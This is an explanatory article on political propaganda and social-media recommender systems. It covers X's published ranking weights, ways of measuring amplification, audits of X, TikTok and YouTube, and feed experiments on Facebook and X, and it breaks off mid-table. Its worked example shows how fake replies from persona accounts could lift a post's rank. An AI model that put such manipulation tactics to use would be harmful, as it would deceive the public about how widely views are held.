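# Political propaganda and recommendation algorithms on large social media platforms: documented cases, detection and attribution

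## Computational propaganda and how a feed is ranked

Computational propaganda is the use of automation, algorithms and fake or hired accounts to manipulate public opinion. Governments, political parties and hired firms practise it on the largest social media platforms, including Facebook, X (formerly Twitter), TikTok and YouTube. Each platform runs a recommender system, the software that selects and orders the posts, videos or accounts a user sees. Propagandists have to consider this software as well as their audience, because it largely determines how many people see a message.

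Social media feeds used to be chronological, showing posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. An algorithmic feed orders posts by predicted interest and usually mixes in some from accounts the user does not follow. The Yale Review essay *Computational Propaganda* ties the change to the volume of posts, which was more than anyone could scroll through, and to the platforms' reliance on advertising, which depends on people staying and reacting.

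### Where the terms come from

The term "computational propaganda" comes from the researchers Samuel Woolley and Philip Howard. They began in 2013 with questions about bots, Woolley recalled in an interview (Tech Policy Press, *Samuel Woolley on Manufacturing Consensus*). *Political Communication, Computational Propaganda, and Autonomous Agents* (Woolley and Howard, 2016) first defined the term very broadly, as an "assemblage of social media platforms, autonomous agents, and big data" that serves to manipulate public opinion. Later writers tend to quote *Computational Propaganda Worldwide* (Woolley and Howard, 2017), which describes the use of "algorithms, automation, and human curation" to deliberately spread misleading information.

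Unlike the earlier version, the later one requires the information to be misleading, which fits the practice less well. Propaganda often relies on partial truths, and a hundred fake accounts applauding an accurate news story still deceive people about how many others agree with it.

Computational propaganda also involves human curation. For the 2017 project, 12 researchers studied nine countries, interviewed 65 experts and analysed tens of millions of posts. Woolley and Howard concluded that the most powerful campaigns used bots and trolls (people who post to provoke or harass) together. In Taiwan, for instance, the researchers found that propaganda from mainland China was heavily coordinated but not fully automated.

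A bot is an account whose posting is wholly or mostly controlled by software. Many bots are harmless and deliver news or collect information. Woolley and Howard use the term "political bot" for a program that imitates real people to manipulate opinion. A persona account is an account run under an invented identity, whether or not software does the posting. A hired writer posting under a false name therefore runs a persona account but not a bot, and a bot that openly identifies itself as a news service is not a persona account. Woolley calls fake accounts run by people "sock puppets", which is confusing because researchers often use the same term for their own test accounts.

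The rest of the vocabulary comes from Facebook. In April 2017, after the 2016 US presidential election, members of its security team published a paper on what they had seen. *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017) defined information operations, or influence operations, as actions by governments or organised non-state groups "to distort domestic or foreign political sentiment", usually for a strategic end. A later Facebook definition, quoted on the University of Southern California's election-security site (USC, 2021), is "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal". Neither definition requires a foreign actor. Facebook estimated that domestic actors ran about half of the operations it removed between 2017 and 2021.

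Neither wording includes secrecy, so the term "influence operation" could cover a state broadcaster that argues its government's case under its own name. The term is more useful if it is limited to organised efforts to sway public debate that hide who is behind them or how they work.

Weedon and colleagues also used the term "false amplifiers" for inauthentic accounts that act together to manipulate political discussion. The accounts might post the same text in several groups at once, coordinate likes on one another's posts, or set up a sham grassroots group that real people then join. Some networks consisted of many nearly empty profiles, and others of a few carefully built personas. The team wrote that people rather than automated processes drove most of this activity on Facebook, citing actions that required language skills and some knowledge of the target country's politics.

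This idea was the forerunner of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the term that Facebook's parent company, Meta, now uses for groups of accounts that work together to mislead, "where the use of fake accounts is central to the operation". *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) quotes that wording from Meta. Facebook's team looked for false amplification in the accounts and their behaviour, not in what the posts said, so a network could break the rules without publishing any false statements.

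Behaviour can be coordinated without being inauthentic. Di Marco and colleagues use "coordinated behaviour" to mean an exceptional similarity in what users do, whoever they are. Fans pushing a hashtag can show such similarity, and so can strangers who happen to react to the same event. Researchers can measure similarity from posts alone, but deciding whether the behaviour is inauthentic takes a further judgement, which has hard cases of its own.

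Usage outside these two groups is loose. *Bots and Computational Propaganda*, a review of the academic literature, treats "information operations", "influence operations", "information warfare" and "online astroturfing" as largely overlapping terms.

### How a feed ranks posts

X is a convenient example because no other major network has published parts of its ranking code. The release has gaps, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* quotes a computer scientist who calls an earlier 2026 version "redacted". The order of operations is still clear enough.

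According to X's documentation, the system first collects candidate posts, which are recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts that a retrieval model finds elsewhere on the platform. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts per request. The retrieval model looks for posts that match a numerical profile of the user, based partly on the user's recent reactions.

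A neural network then estimates about sixty quantities for each candidate post. Most are probabilities that this viewer will take a specific action, such as liking the post, replying to it, reposting it, copying its link, reporting it, or following or muting its author. A few are amounts, such as the number of seconds the viewer will spend looking at the post.

The system then combines the predictions into one number. It multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

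score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + … and so on for every predicted action.

In August 2026, X's weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, about 4 for a follow, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for copying the link, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. Unwelcome reactions carry negative weights, as low as −234 for a report. X keeps changing these numbers, and by early December the weight for a like was 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who goes through each release. In 2023, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP).

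The weights in these ratios multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, not counts of likes and links a post has already received. Hutchinson's report that a copied link equals 40 likes is therefore right about the weights, but wrong if it suggests that the system counts past actions. Rare actions also have larger weights partly because their tiny probabilities would otherwise add almost nothing to the sum. Nothing in the formula makes one report cancel 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), a popular claim that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* refutes.

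After computing the sum, the system adjusts the scores and filters the posts. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one busy account does not fill the page. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow lose a quarter of their score. Separate rules can remove a post or put a warning in front of it, and they are stricter for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. The system selects 50 posts and shows 35, which leaves spares in case some are removed late.

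Finally, the viewer reacts or scrolls past, and the system uses these responses to update the viewer's profile and train the prediction model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* identifies this feedback loop, along with the configuration and the trained models, as what matters for understanding a feed's effects. The code alone reveals little about the loop. It shows that a reply has a weight of 5, but not which posts the model expects people to reply to.

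### An example with fake replies

In a hypothetical example, a platform predicts only two reactions, likes and replies, and weights them 1 and 10. The ratio matches X's in August 2026, but the probabilities are invented.

| Post | Predicted like | Predicted reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 |
| B, after fake replies | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 |

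More viewers would like post B, but post A ranks higher because more viewers would reply to it. If an operator then has a network of persona accounts reply to B, its predicted reply rate rises from 0.002 to 0.01, which raises its score to 0.18 and moves it above A.

B passes A as soon as its predicted reply rate exceeds 0.007, an increase of half a percentage point. To get the same result through likes, the operator would have to raise the predicted like rate from 0.08 to above 0.13, an increase of five percentage points. Published weights therefore give an operator some idea of which reaction is worth faking.

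It is uncertain whether fake replies raise a post's predicted engagement. X's published formula does not count the replies a post receives, so a burst of fake ones helps only if it changes the model's predictions about other viewers, for instance by getting into the training data. Other parts of the system may be easier to manipulate directly. By Mick's reading of the code, X tests some new posts from smaller accounts by showing them to strangers, at around the sixteenth place in the feed, and early likes help determine which posts are chosen. A few dozen fake likes might matter more at that stage than thousands would later, though this is an inference from the code and has not been shown in a live feed.

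In November 2026 X also added labels for posts written to attract replies. X says predicted replies on such a post "are not counted". If post B got that label, its score would drop to 0.08 and post A would rank above it again. The public code is missing one switch for this feature, so it may not be live yet. Other labels apply to replies that arrive suspiciously fast or look machine-written.

Trending lists are easier to manipulate than a personalised feed because they respond to many accounts sharing the same word, link or hashtag at the same time. An essay in The Yale Review describes two ways to exploit them. A propagandist can flood a hashtag that people already follow, or use bots and personas to start a trend from nothing. The second method creates what the essay calls "manufactured consensus", the impression that many people hold a view when they may not.

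### Three questions to keep apart

Public argument about feeds and propaganda tends to run three questions together.

A feed's ranking could favour one political side even if nobody manipulates it and none of its code refers to politics. If one party's supporters reply to posts more than another's, a formula that gives replies heavy weight will promote the posts they argue over. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that many conservatives thought the old Twitter was limiting their reach, while critics of Elon Musk, X's present owner, accuse him of raising the reach of like-minded accounts. Testing such claims requires another feed for comparison, and the choice of that feed is disputed.

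Another question is whether an operator exploits the ranking, which requires evidence of what particular accounts did. *There is No Universal Election Integrity Playbook for Platforms* (Corbeil and Ferentinos, 2026) describes a case from the 2026 US midterm campaign. Researchers linked an AI-generated video attacking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. The original post on X attracted little attention for 12 hours. Then larger verified accounts amplified it, and it went on to receive more than 850,000 views. This is good evidence of reach but much weaker evidence that anyone exploited the ranking, because the larger accounts had their own followers and the view total doesn't show how many views came from them and how many from the ranking.

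View counts do not show whether propaganda changes what people think or talk about. Someone can watch the Talarico video and disbelieve it, or have made up their mind long before. *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026) summarises an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, which suggests that the algorithmic feed may shift opinions even with no propaganda operator involved. Propaganda can also change what people discuss without changing their opinions. A reporter who debunks a manufactured trend may leave every reader's opinion unchanged but still get the whole country talking about the propagandist's subject that day.

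## Algorithmic amplification and how it is measured

Algorithmic amplification is the extra reach that a post or account gets from ranking, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is the other feed that any claim of favouritism needs for comparison. As a formula:

amplification = (reach under ranking ÷ reach under the baseline) − 1

Suppose 600 out of 10,000 users see a post in their ranked feeds. If a chronological feed would have shown it to 400 of them, the post's amplification is 600 ÷ 400 − 1, or 50%. Another baseline is an engagement-matched feed, which gives a post the exposure that posts with similar numbers of likes and comments usually get. If that feed would have shown the post to 550 users, the post's amplification is only about 9%.

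Both figures are correct. The 50% comes from the chronological baseline and includes whatever the post gained from being popular, so it measures how much ranking changes what people see. The engagement-matched baseline gives 9% because it leaves out most of that gain, which makes it the right baseline for testing whether a platform favours a party beyond its popularity.

A chronological feed is also biased, because it favours people who post often and leaves out accounts the user does not follow unless someone reposts them. If a post would have reached four followers in a chronological feed and ranking shows it to 400 people, its amplification is 9,900%, mostly because the chronological baseline was tiny.

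Amplification can also be measured against a recommender's own first recommendations. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), an audit of YouTube's news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign, took as its baseline the first recommendations, which did not yet depend on anything the account had watched. It then estimated how the last video watched changed the odds of each kind of recommendation in steps two to five. With this baseline, a political lean in the first recommendations does not count as amplification.

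### Twitter's control group

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the chronological timeline. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts with a 4% sample of users who had the ranked timeline. The study counted a post as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

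"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" measured how much further posts from national legislators spread in Twitter's ranked timeline than in its chronological one. It covered 3,634 accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, the largest mainstream party of the right was amplified more than its counterpart on the left. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less than moderate parties in the same country, contrary to the common belief that ranked feeds favor political extremes.

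The advantage for the right disappeared when Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians individually. Amplification was 400% for some politicians and below zero for others, but party membership did not predict who got more.

Two parties can differ in amplification even when their individual politicians do not, because politicians share audiences. For example, if each party has two politicians and ranking raises every politician's reach from 100 users to 150, each politician's amplification is 50%. Suppose party A's politicians reach the same 100 people in the chronological feed, while party B's reach 200 different people between them. If each pair reaches 250 different people in the ranked feed, party A's amplification is 150% and party B's is 25%. The party figure is better for studying how many citizens hear from a party, while the individual figure is better for testing whether ranking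 penalises a politician for belonging to it.

Random assignment makes this study hard to match, but the ranking algorithm still affected the control group. People in that group saw posts that users with ranked feeds had found and reposted, so Huszár and colleagues thought their figures probably understated the true effect. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the algorithm being tested kept changing. The results describe Twitter in 2020, before Musk bought it and before the company rebuilt much of its ranking system.

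Researchers can also assign real users to a feed. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment on X that did this, though the experiment was mainly about opinions.

### Audit accounts

An audit account is a test account that researchers create to record what a recommender system shows it. The main advantage is that researchers control the account's profile and behavior. Two audit accounts can watch the same videos for the same number of seconds and differ only in the age on their profiles, which is impossible to arrange with two real people. The main weakness is that scripted accounts don't behave like real users, and a platform may respond to them differently.

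Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, tried to make test accounts behave more realistically. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from election day in November 2024 and had a language model decide what each account would like, follow or ignore. The model worked from one of 14 invented profiles, which the researchers based on census data and a survey of American political types. Each profile had 80 accounts, some of which showed X a different age, gender or location while the instructions to the model stayed the same. Any average difference between these accounts should therefore come from how X responds to the changed detail.

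Every account browsed both the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed, and the accounts recorded over 200,000 post views in total. The For You feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning material than the Following feed. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to accounts with right-leaning profiles than the Following feed did. Changing an account's age, gender or location made almost no difference on average, although it did for some profiles.

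Here too, the chronological Following feed is an imperfect baseline. The accounts could follow people they came across while browsing, so the feed partly reflects earlier recommendations. The model's simulation of how a conservative or a progressive uses X may also be a caricature. That matters little when comparing accounts with the same profile, but it could distort comparisons between left and right.

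*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), another audit of X, used 120 accounts in October and November 2024 and listed the users whom X recommended most often. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts mostly got users from their own side, and balanced accounts got a roughly even mix. This result is compatible with the seemingly less fair feed that Morosini and colleagues found, because the effect of recommendations depends on the baseline they are compared with. If the people a user follows lean left, an evenly mixed set of recommendations still moves the feed to the right.

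Audits can also measure how fast a feed adapts. *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (EPJ Data Science, 2026) gave automated accounts different interests and let them engage with the For You feed. Videos matching an account's interest became more common, typically within the first 200 videos. The more strongly TikTok amplified the interest, the fewer different hashtags the account encountered. Because the baseline is the account's own earlier feed, a rise means that TikTok adapts to what a user watches, not that it favors the subject.

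Platforms also rank the comments below a video. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, trained accounts to lean left or right and kept the 17 whose For You feeds showed that the training had worked. They compared the comments each account saw under 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 US election. All the accounts saw largely the same top comments, but for some videos the order differed more between left and right accounts than among accounts on the same side.

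### TikTok in the 2024 US election

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) is the most thorough audit of a feed's partisan balance. It reports 323 experiments in New York, Texas and Georgia. TikTok suits this kind of study because its For You algorithm selects nearly everything a user sees.

Each week from 30 April 2024, the team created 21 new accounts on 21 phones and faked the phones' locations. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos from channels supporting one party, for a minute each. They then spent six days on the For You feed, watching ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each. Three accounts a week, all in Georgia, skipped the partisan videos. The team matched the Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes so that neither side's accounts started with more popular material.

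Only 323 of the 567 attempts produced enough data, because TikTok suspended some accounts and others lost their internet connection. The remaining accounts recorded over 280,000 recommendations in 27 weeks. Three language models labelled the videos as supporting or attacking a party, and the team used the majority label. The models could label only videos with an English transcript, about 23% of the unique videos recommended to the accounts.

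Co-partisan videos, which supported an account's own party or attacked the other one, were about 11.5% more common in the feeds of Republican-seeded accounts than in those of Democratic-seeded ones. Cross-partisan videos were about 7.5% more common for the Democratic-seeded accounts. Nearly all of that difference came from attacks on the Democrats:

| Cross-partisan videos | Democratic-seeded accounts | Republican-seeded accounts |
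|---|---|---|
| Supporting the other party | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Attacking the account's own party | 14.2% | 5.8% |

The 7.5% appears from the table to be a difference in percentage points. The relative gap is much larger, since the Democratic-seeded accounts saw about twice as much cross-partisan material as the Republican-seeded ones.

The study compares two groups of accounts with each other and has no chronological feed for comparison, so none of these figures is an amplification ratio as defined by the formula above. The implied baseline is a feed that treats both groups symmetrically. A neutral recommender would produce such a feed only if the two parties' videos and audiences were also symmetrical.

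Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether engagement could explain the gap by simulating feeds that picked videos at random, with a higher chance for those with more likes, comments, shares or followers. An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, describes 48 models, which combined 16 measures of engagement with three ways of treating older videos. On a scale from −1 (all Democratic-aligned) to +1 (all Republican-aligned), the real recommendations scored about 0.2. Every simulated feed scored well below that, and most leaned Democratic.

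The team also checked whether Democrats might be drawing Republican videos into their own feeds by commenting on them, and found no sign of this. About 12.9% of the comments on Democratic-aligned videos favoured the Republicans, while 8.5% of those on Republican-aligned videos favoured the Democrats. The difference was not statistically significant.

Signals that only TikTok can see, such as how long people watch, could still explain the gap. The Republican advantage on the public measures that favoured Republican videos, taken together, would have to be 9.4 times as large to explain it. In the earlier version, Ibrahim and colleagues argued that a hidden measure with such a large difference probably does not exist.

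This conclusion seems too confident. The simulated feeds treat engagement as one total per video, whereas a personalised feed depends on predictions about a particular viewer, as X's published formula does. A video with few likes overall could still strongly hold the attention of people who watch Democratic politicians. The tests are therefore strong evidence against the idea that TikTok simply showed everyone the most popular videos, but weaker evidence against the idea that it showed each account what similar users tend to watch.

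Eight of the 12 Democratic seed channels belonged to officeholders, while most of the Republican ones belonged to independent creators. TikTok may therefore have recommended videos to one group of accounts as fans of official political clips and to the other as fans of influencers. If people who watch official clips also watch more criticism of the officials, some of the gap could come from the choice of channels. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the accounts may have inherited such differences.

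*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* cites a 2023 audit by the same group, which found that YouTube's political recommendations in the United States leaned left, the opposite of its TikTok result. Together, the two results make it less likely that the group's methods always produce a Republican skew, or that all large platforms favour the same side. They can't show which platform is closer to neutral, because the supply of content, the audiences and the amount of choice users have all differ between the two.

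### Recommendations donated by real users

Researchers can avoid artificial accounts by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that copies the recommendations on their screens. This provides data from real users with real histories, but researchers cannot see what another feed would have shown the same person, and volunteers may not be typical users.

*Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) examines what X's recommender had learned about users' politics. The study uses more than 2.5 million "Who to follow" suggestions that X showed to 682 volunteers in France, who donated them between January 2023 and May 2024.

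According to X's publications, the system represents each user as a point in a high-dimensional space and suggests accounts whose points fit the user's well. X does not release the points, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated them by looking for positions in 256 dimensions that would best predict the suggestions they had collected and the accounts that people already followed. Given one account that X had suggested and one that it had not, their reconstruction scored the suggested one higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

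They then searched the space for the direction that best matched users' positions on a left-right scale. The correlation was 0.887, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.562 for age and 0.384 for gender. Searching 256 dimensions would find some match even in random numbers, but with the 8,249 users whose leaning they had estimated, chance alone would give a correlation of only about 0.18.

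A more serious difficulty is that both sides of the comparison use data on follows: the left-right scale comes from which politicians people follow, and the reconstruction also uses the network of who follows whom. Part of the 0.887 therefore reflects the fact that people's follows reveal their politics. The finding is still useful, because X's real system is also trained on follows. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti removed the left-right information from their reconstruction, the suggested accounts became more politically varied and covered almost the same topics.

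In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained a simple recommender on what nearly 40,000 X users had shared. It arranged the users from left to right without being given any political labels, which shows that a recommender can sort people by politics without anyone intending it to. The same arrangement can help left-wing users find left-wing accounts and right-wing users find right-wing ones, so the sorting does not by itself favour either side.

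### From a skewed feed to a biased design

Researchers can observe a skew in what people see, but saying that a biased design caused it is a further claim. In the 2025 version of their TikTok paper, Ibrahim and colleagues wrote of "a significant Republican bias in TikTok's recommendation algorithm". In the Nature version, they refer to a skew in the recommendations and state that the data cannot determine the mechanism. Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, made a stronger claim in a comment reported in PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*. He said that differences in how people engage with the content can't explain the results, but the paper rules out only differences in engagement that outsiders can observe.

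One alternative explanation is supply. If one party's supporters make more videos, or more videos that suit the platform, a neutral recommender will show more of them. The evidence on TikTok is mixed. Among the 50 largest channels on each side in the 2025 version of the study, the Republican ones had more followers (87.3 million against 66.8 million), while the Democratic ones had published more videos (about 84,000 against 49,000) and had more total likes. But TikTok had recommended these channels to the audit accounts, so the figures do not independently measure what was available.

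Audience behaviour could also produce a skew. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (2025) examined 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently attracted more engagement. A feed that rewards engagement would be expected to favour attacks, and whichever party made the more engaging ones. But in the TikTok audit, attack videos had more views and likes than supportive ones without getting much more engagement per view, so a simple preference for anger among viewers probably doesn't fully explain the skew.

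Even if audiences cause a skew, the platform is still partly responsible for it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X, points out that the weights in a ranking formula, unlike the predictions, are the platform's own judgement of what each reaction is worth. A heavy weight on replies could help the more argumentative party even if the company had no political aim. Calling that "bias" makes it unclear whether the company intended the result or only tolerated it.

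Errors in political labels can create or hide a skew. Huszár and colleagues ran their analysis of American news outlets with two sets of media ratings. With ratings from AllSides, Twitter amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the right slightly more than the left. With ratings from Ad Fontes Media, the partisan left stood out with a low amplification of 10.5%, and most other groups were close together. In the TikTok audit, the language models were given only transcripts, so they would miss a sarcastic face or an on-screen caption. Random mistakes like these would tend to shrink the gap between the parties. They could create the gap only if the models misclassified one party's videos more often than the other's.

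Audit accounts may not receive the same recommendations as real users. The TikTok accounts had stated ages between 22 and 24, existed for a week and watched every recommended video for the same short time. To compare the audit with users' experience, Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content favouring their own party. This agrees with the audit, but the survey asked how feeds had changed over a year, while the audit compared what two groups of accounts received. The survey sample was also 55% Republican and not representative of the country.

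Platforms object that audits using new accounts do not reflect how users typically experience the platform. This was the response when People vs Big Tech, a European movement of over 150 campaign groups and concerned citizens, audited political content this way. The campaigners answered that outsiders have no other way to test the algorithms without access to data from TikTok and X. Both points are fair. Such an audit is good evidence about new accounts, and a platform that considers them untypical could release figures for typical ones.

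X has responded to suspicions about its ranking by publishing code. When it first did so in 2023, it said outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, tested this claim on the 2025 release. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code, ignoring old code that the system no longer used. At 13 points they reached a model, service, list or setting that X had not released, and could trace no further. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

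Some of the numbers X did release may not be the ones in use. For example, Bekavac and Mayer note that the live system may override the one-quarter penalty for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. They also make the general point that outside audits can show that a system behaves in a certain way but not why. The published code is less useful for explaining why than X suggested, because any of the missing parts could contain a political adjustment, or none of them might.

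### Elon Musk's reach in mid-2024

The best-known accusation of deliberate amplification concerns Elon Musk, the owner of X. On 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, Musk endorsed Trump for president. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) used data from January to October 2024 to compare how engagement changed after that date for Musk's posts and for those of other prominent political accounts.

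| Increase after mid-July 2024 | Musk | Comparison accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 52% more |
| Reposts | 238% | 152% | 34% more |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 24% more |

The last column applies the amplification formula with the other accounts' growth as the baseline. For views, the result is 2.38 ÷ 1.57 − 1, or 52%. Graham and Andrejevic emphasised Musk's gains in reposts and likes, but his largest gain relative to the other accounts was in views, the measure closest to reach. This would be expected if X had started showing his posts to more people, or if more people had started looking for them.

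The timing cannot separate these explanations, because Musk endorsed Trump on the day of the attempted assassination. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* quotes the report's abstract, which describes a shift in engagement for all the accounts examined and interprets it as a sign of changes to the platform. The day's events could have caused the same shift. Musk also became much more involved in the campaign over the following months, giving more than $100 million to a pro-Trump group and interviewing Trump on X, so a group of other politicians and commentators is a poor guide to how his audience would have grown without changes to the platform.

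In 2023 about 80 engineers reportedly worked on boosting Musk's posts after one did worse than a similar post by President Biden, which makes another intervention plausible. Graham and Andrejevic wrote that it would be surprising if Musk were not tilting the platform towards Trump, but their figures do not establish that he was. They had limited data because X had restricted researchers' access, and Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* called the findings preliminary. X did not reply to a request for comment before the researchers' article appeared.

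## Whether feed ranking changes political opinions

Data on exposure can't settle whether a skewed feed changes people's political opinions, because a recommender system chooses posts partly using data about the user. People who see many conservative posts are more conservative than average, but that may only be because conservatives follow and watch conservative accounts.

A feed's effect on a person's opinions is the difference between the opinions they hold after using it and those they would have held after using a different feed over the same period. Nobody can observe both, so researchers assign people to feeds at random. With enough people, the groups start out with nearly the same average opinions, and any later difference too large to be due to chance probably comes from the feeds. These experiments test the effects of ranking itself, and measuring the effects of covert operations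 requires other evidence.

The answer also depends on which opinions researchers measure. A feed might change someone's views on policy or current events without changing their partisanship, the party they identify with. It might also change their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Researchers usually measure this gap with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party or its supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

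### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, and 16 other academics worked with researchers at Meta to test the effect of feed ranking during the 2020 US presidential election. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. For three months, the team gave some of them a chronological feed, while a control group kept the platforms' usual ranking.

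The chronological feed led people to spend much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and more on TikTok and YouTube. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that like-minded sources supplied 48.1% of what the chronological group saw on Facebook, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Sources from the other political side supplied 18.7%, compared with 20.7% in the control group. The chronological feed also reduced exposure to uncivil content by almost half, but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds.

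The chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or voter turnout. Guess and colleagues had predicted that it would reduce polarisation.

Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed all reshared posts from people's feeds, which cut the share of untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5%. People knew less about the news afterwards, but their polarisation did not change. The other reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third and had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

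Together, these experiments are good evidence that changing the ranking for a few months did little to affect existing Facebook users' attitudes. They are weaker evidence that ranking never affected those users, because the users had presumably had ranked feeds for years. Some people with chronological feeds also still saw posts that friends had found through ranking, as Twitter's control group did, and those who moved to TikTok switched to another algorithmic feed.

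Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who monitored Meta's collaboration with the academics, concluded that the company had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". He still called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, according to Iyer. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

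### Meta's emergency changes

The control group had Facebook's normal ranking for only part of the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using a different Meta dataset, they found that the share of news views from untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. The drop began around election day, 3 November, 40 days into the 90-day experiment.

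Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Meta had announced them publicly, but Wagner said the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News.

The criticism mainly affects the experiment's finding on untrustworthy content. Guess and colleagues reported 40.9% less of it in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 posts for every 100. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment, normal ranking would have shown about 78 posts (59 ÷ 0.76), still 22% fewer than the chronological feed.

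By this rough calculation, the emergency changes could explain nearly half of the difference. The true proportion could be higher or lower because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, the changes were in place for only part of the experiment, and a surge of election misinformation may have hidden some of the changes' effect.

The criticism is less damaging to the finding on attitudes, because Bagchi and colleagues measured what news users viewed, not their attitudes, and the experiment that removed reshares cut untrustworthy news by more than half without changing polarisation. Still, combining Facebook's normal and emergency rankings in the control group could have hidden an effect if the normal ranking polarises people and the emergency version does not.

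Guess and colleagues published a reply alongside the criticism in *Science*. They had already acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That general caveat is fair, but readers could not have learned from it that the ranking had changed halfway through the study.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment on X conducted without Meta's involvement. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned each to the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological Following feed. They paid participants to keep to that feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

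About a quarter of the participants used the chronological feed before the experiment. Of these, 626 stayed on it and 580 switched to the algorithmic feed. Of those who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,918 stayed and 1,841 switched to the chronological one. This let the researchers measure what happens both when people start using the algorithm and when they stop.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed | Effect of switching on, in points (95% confidence interval) | Effect of switching off, in points |
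|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |

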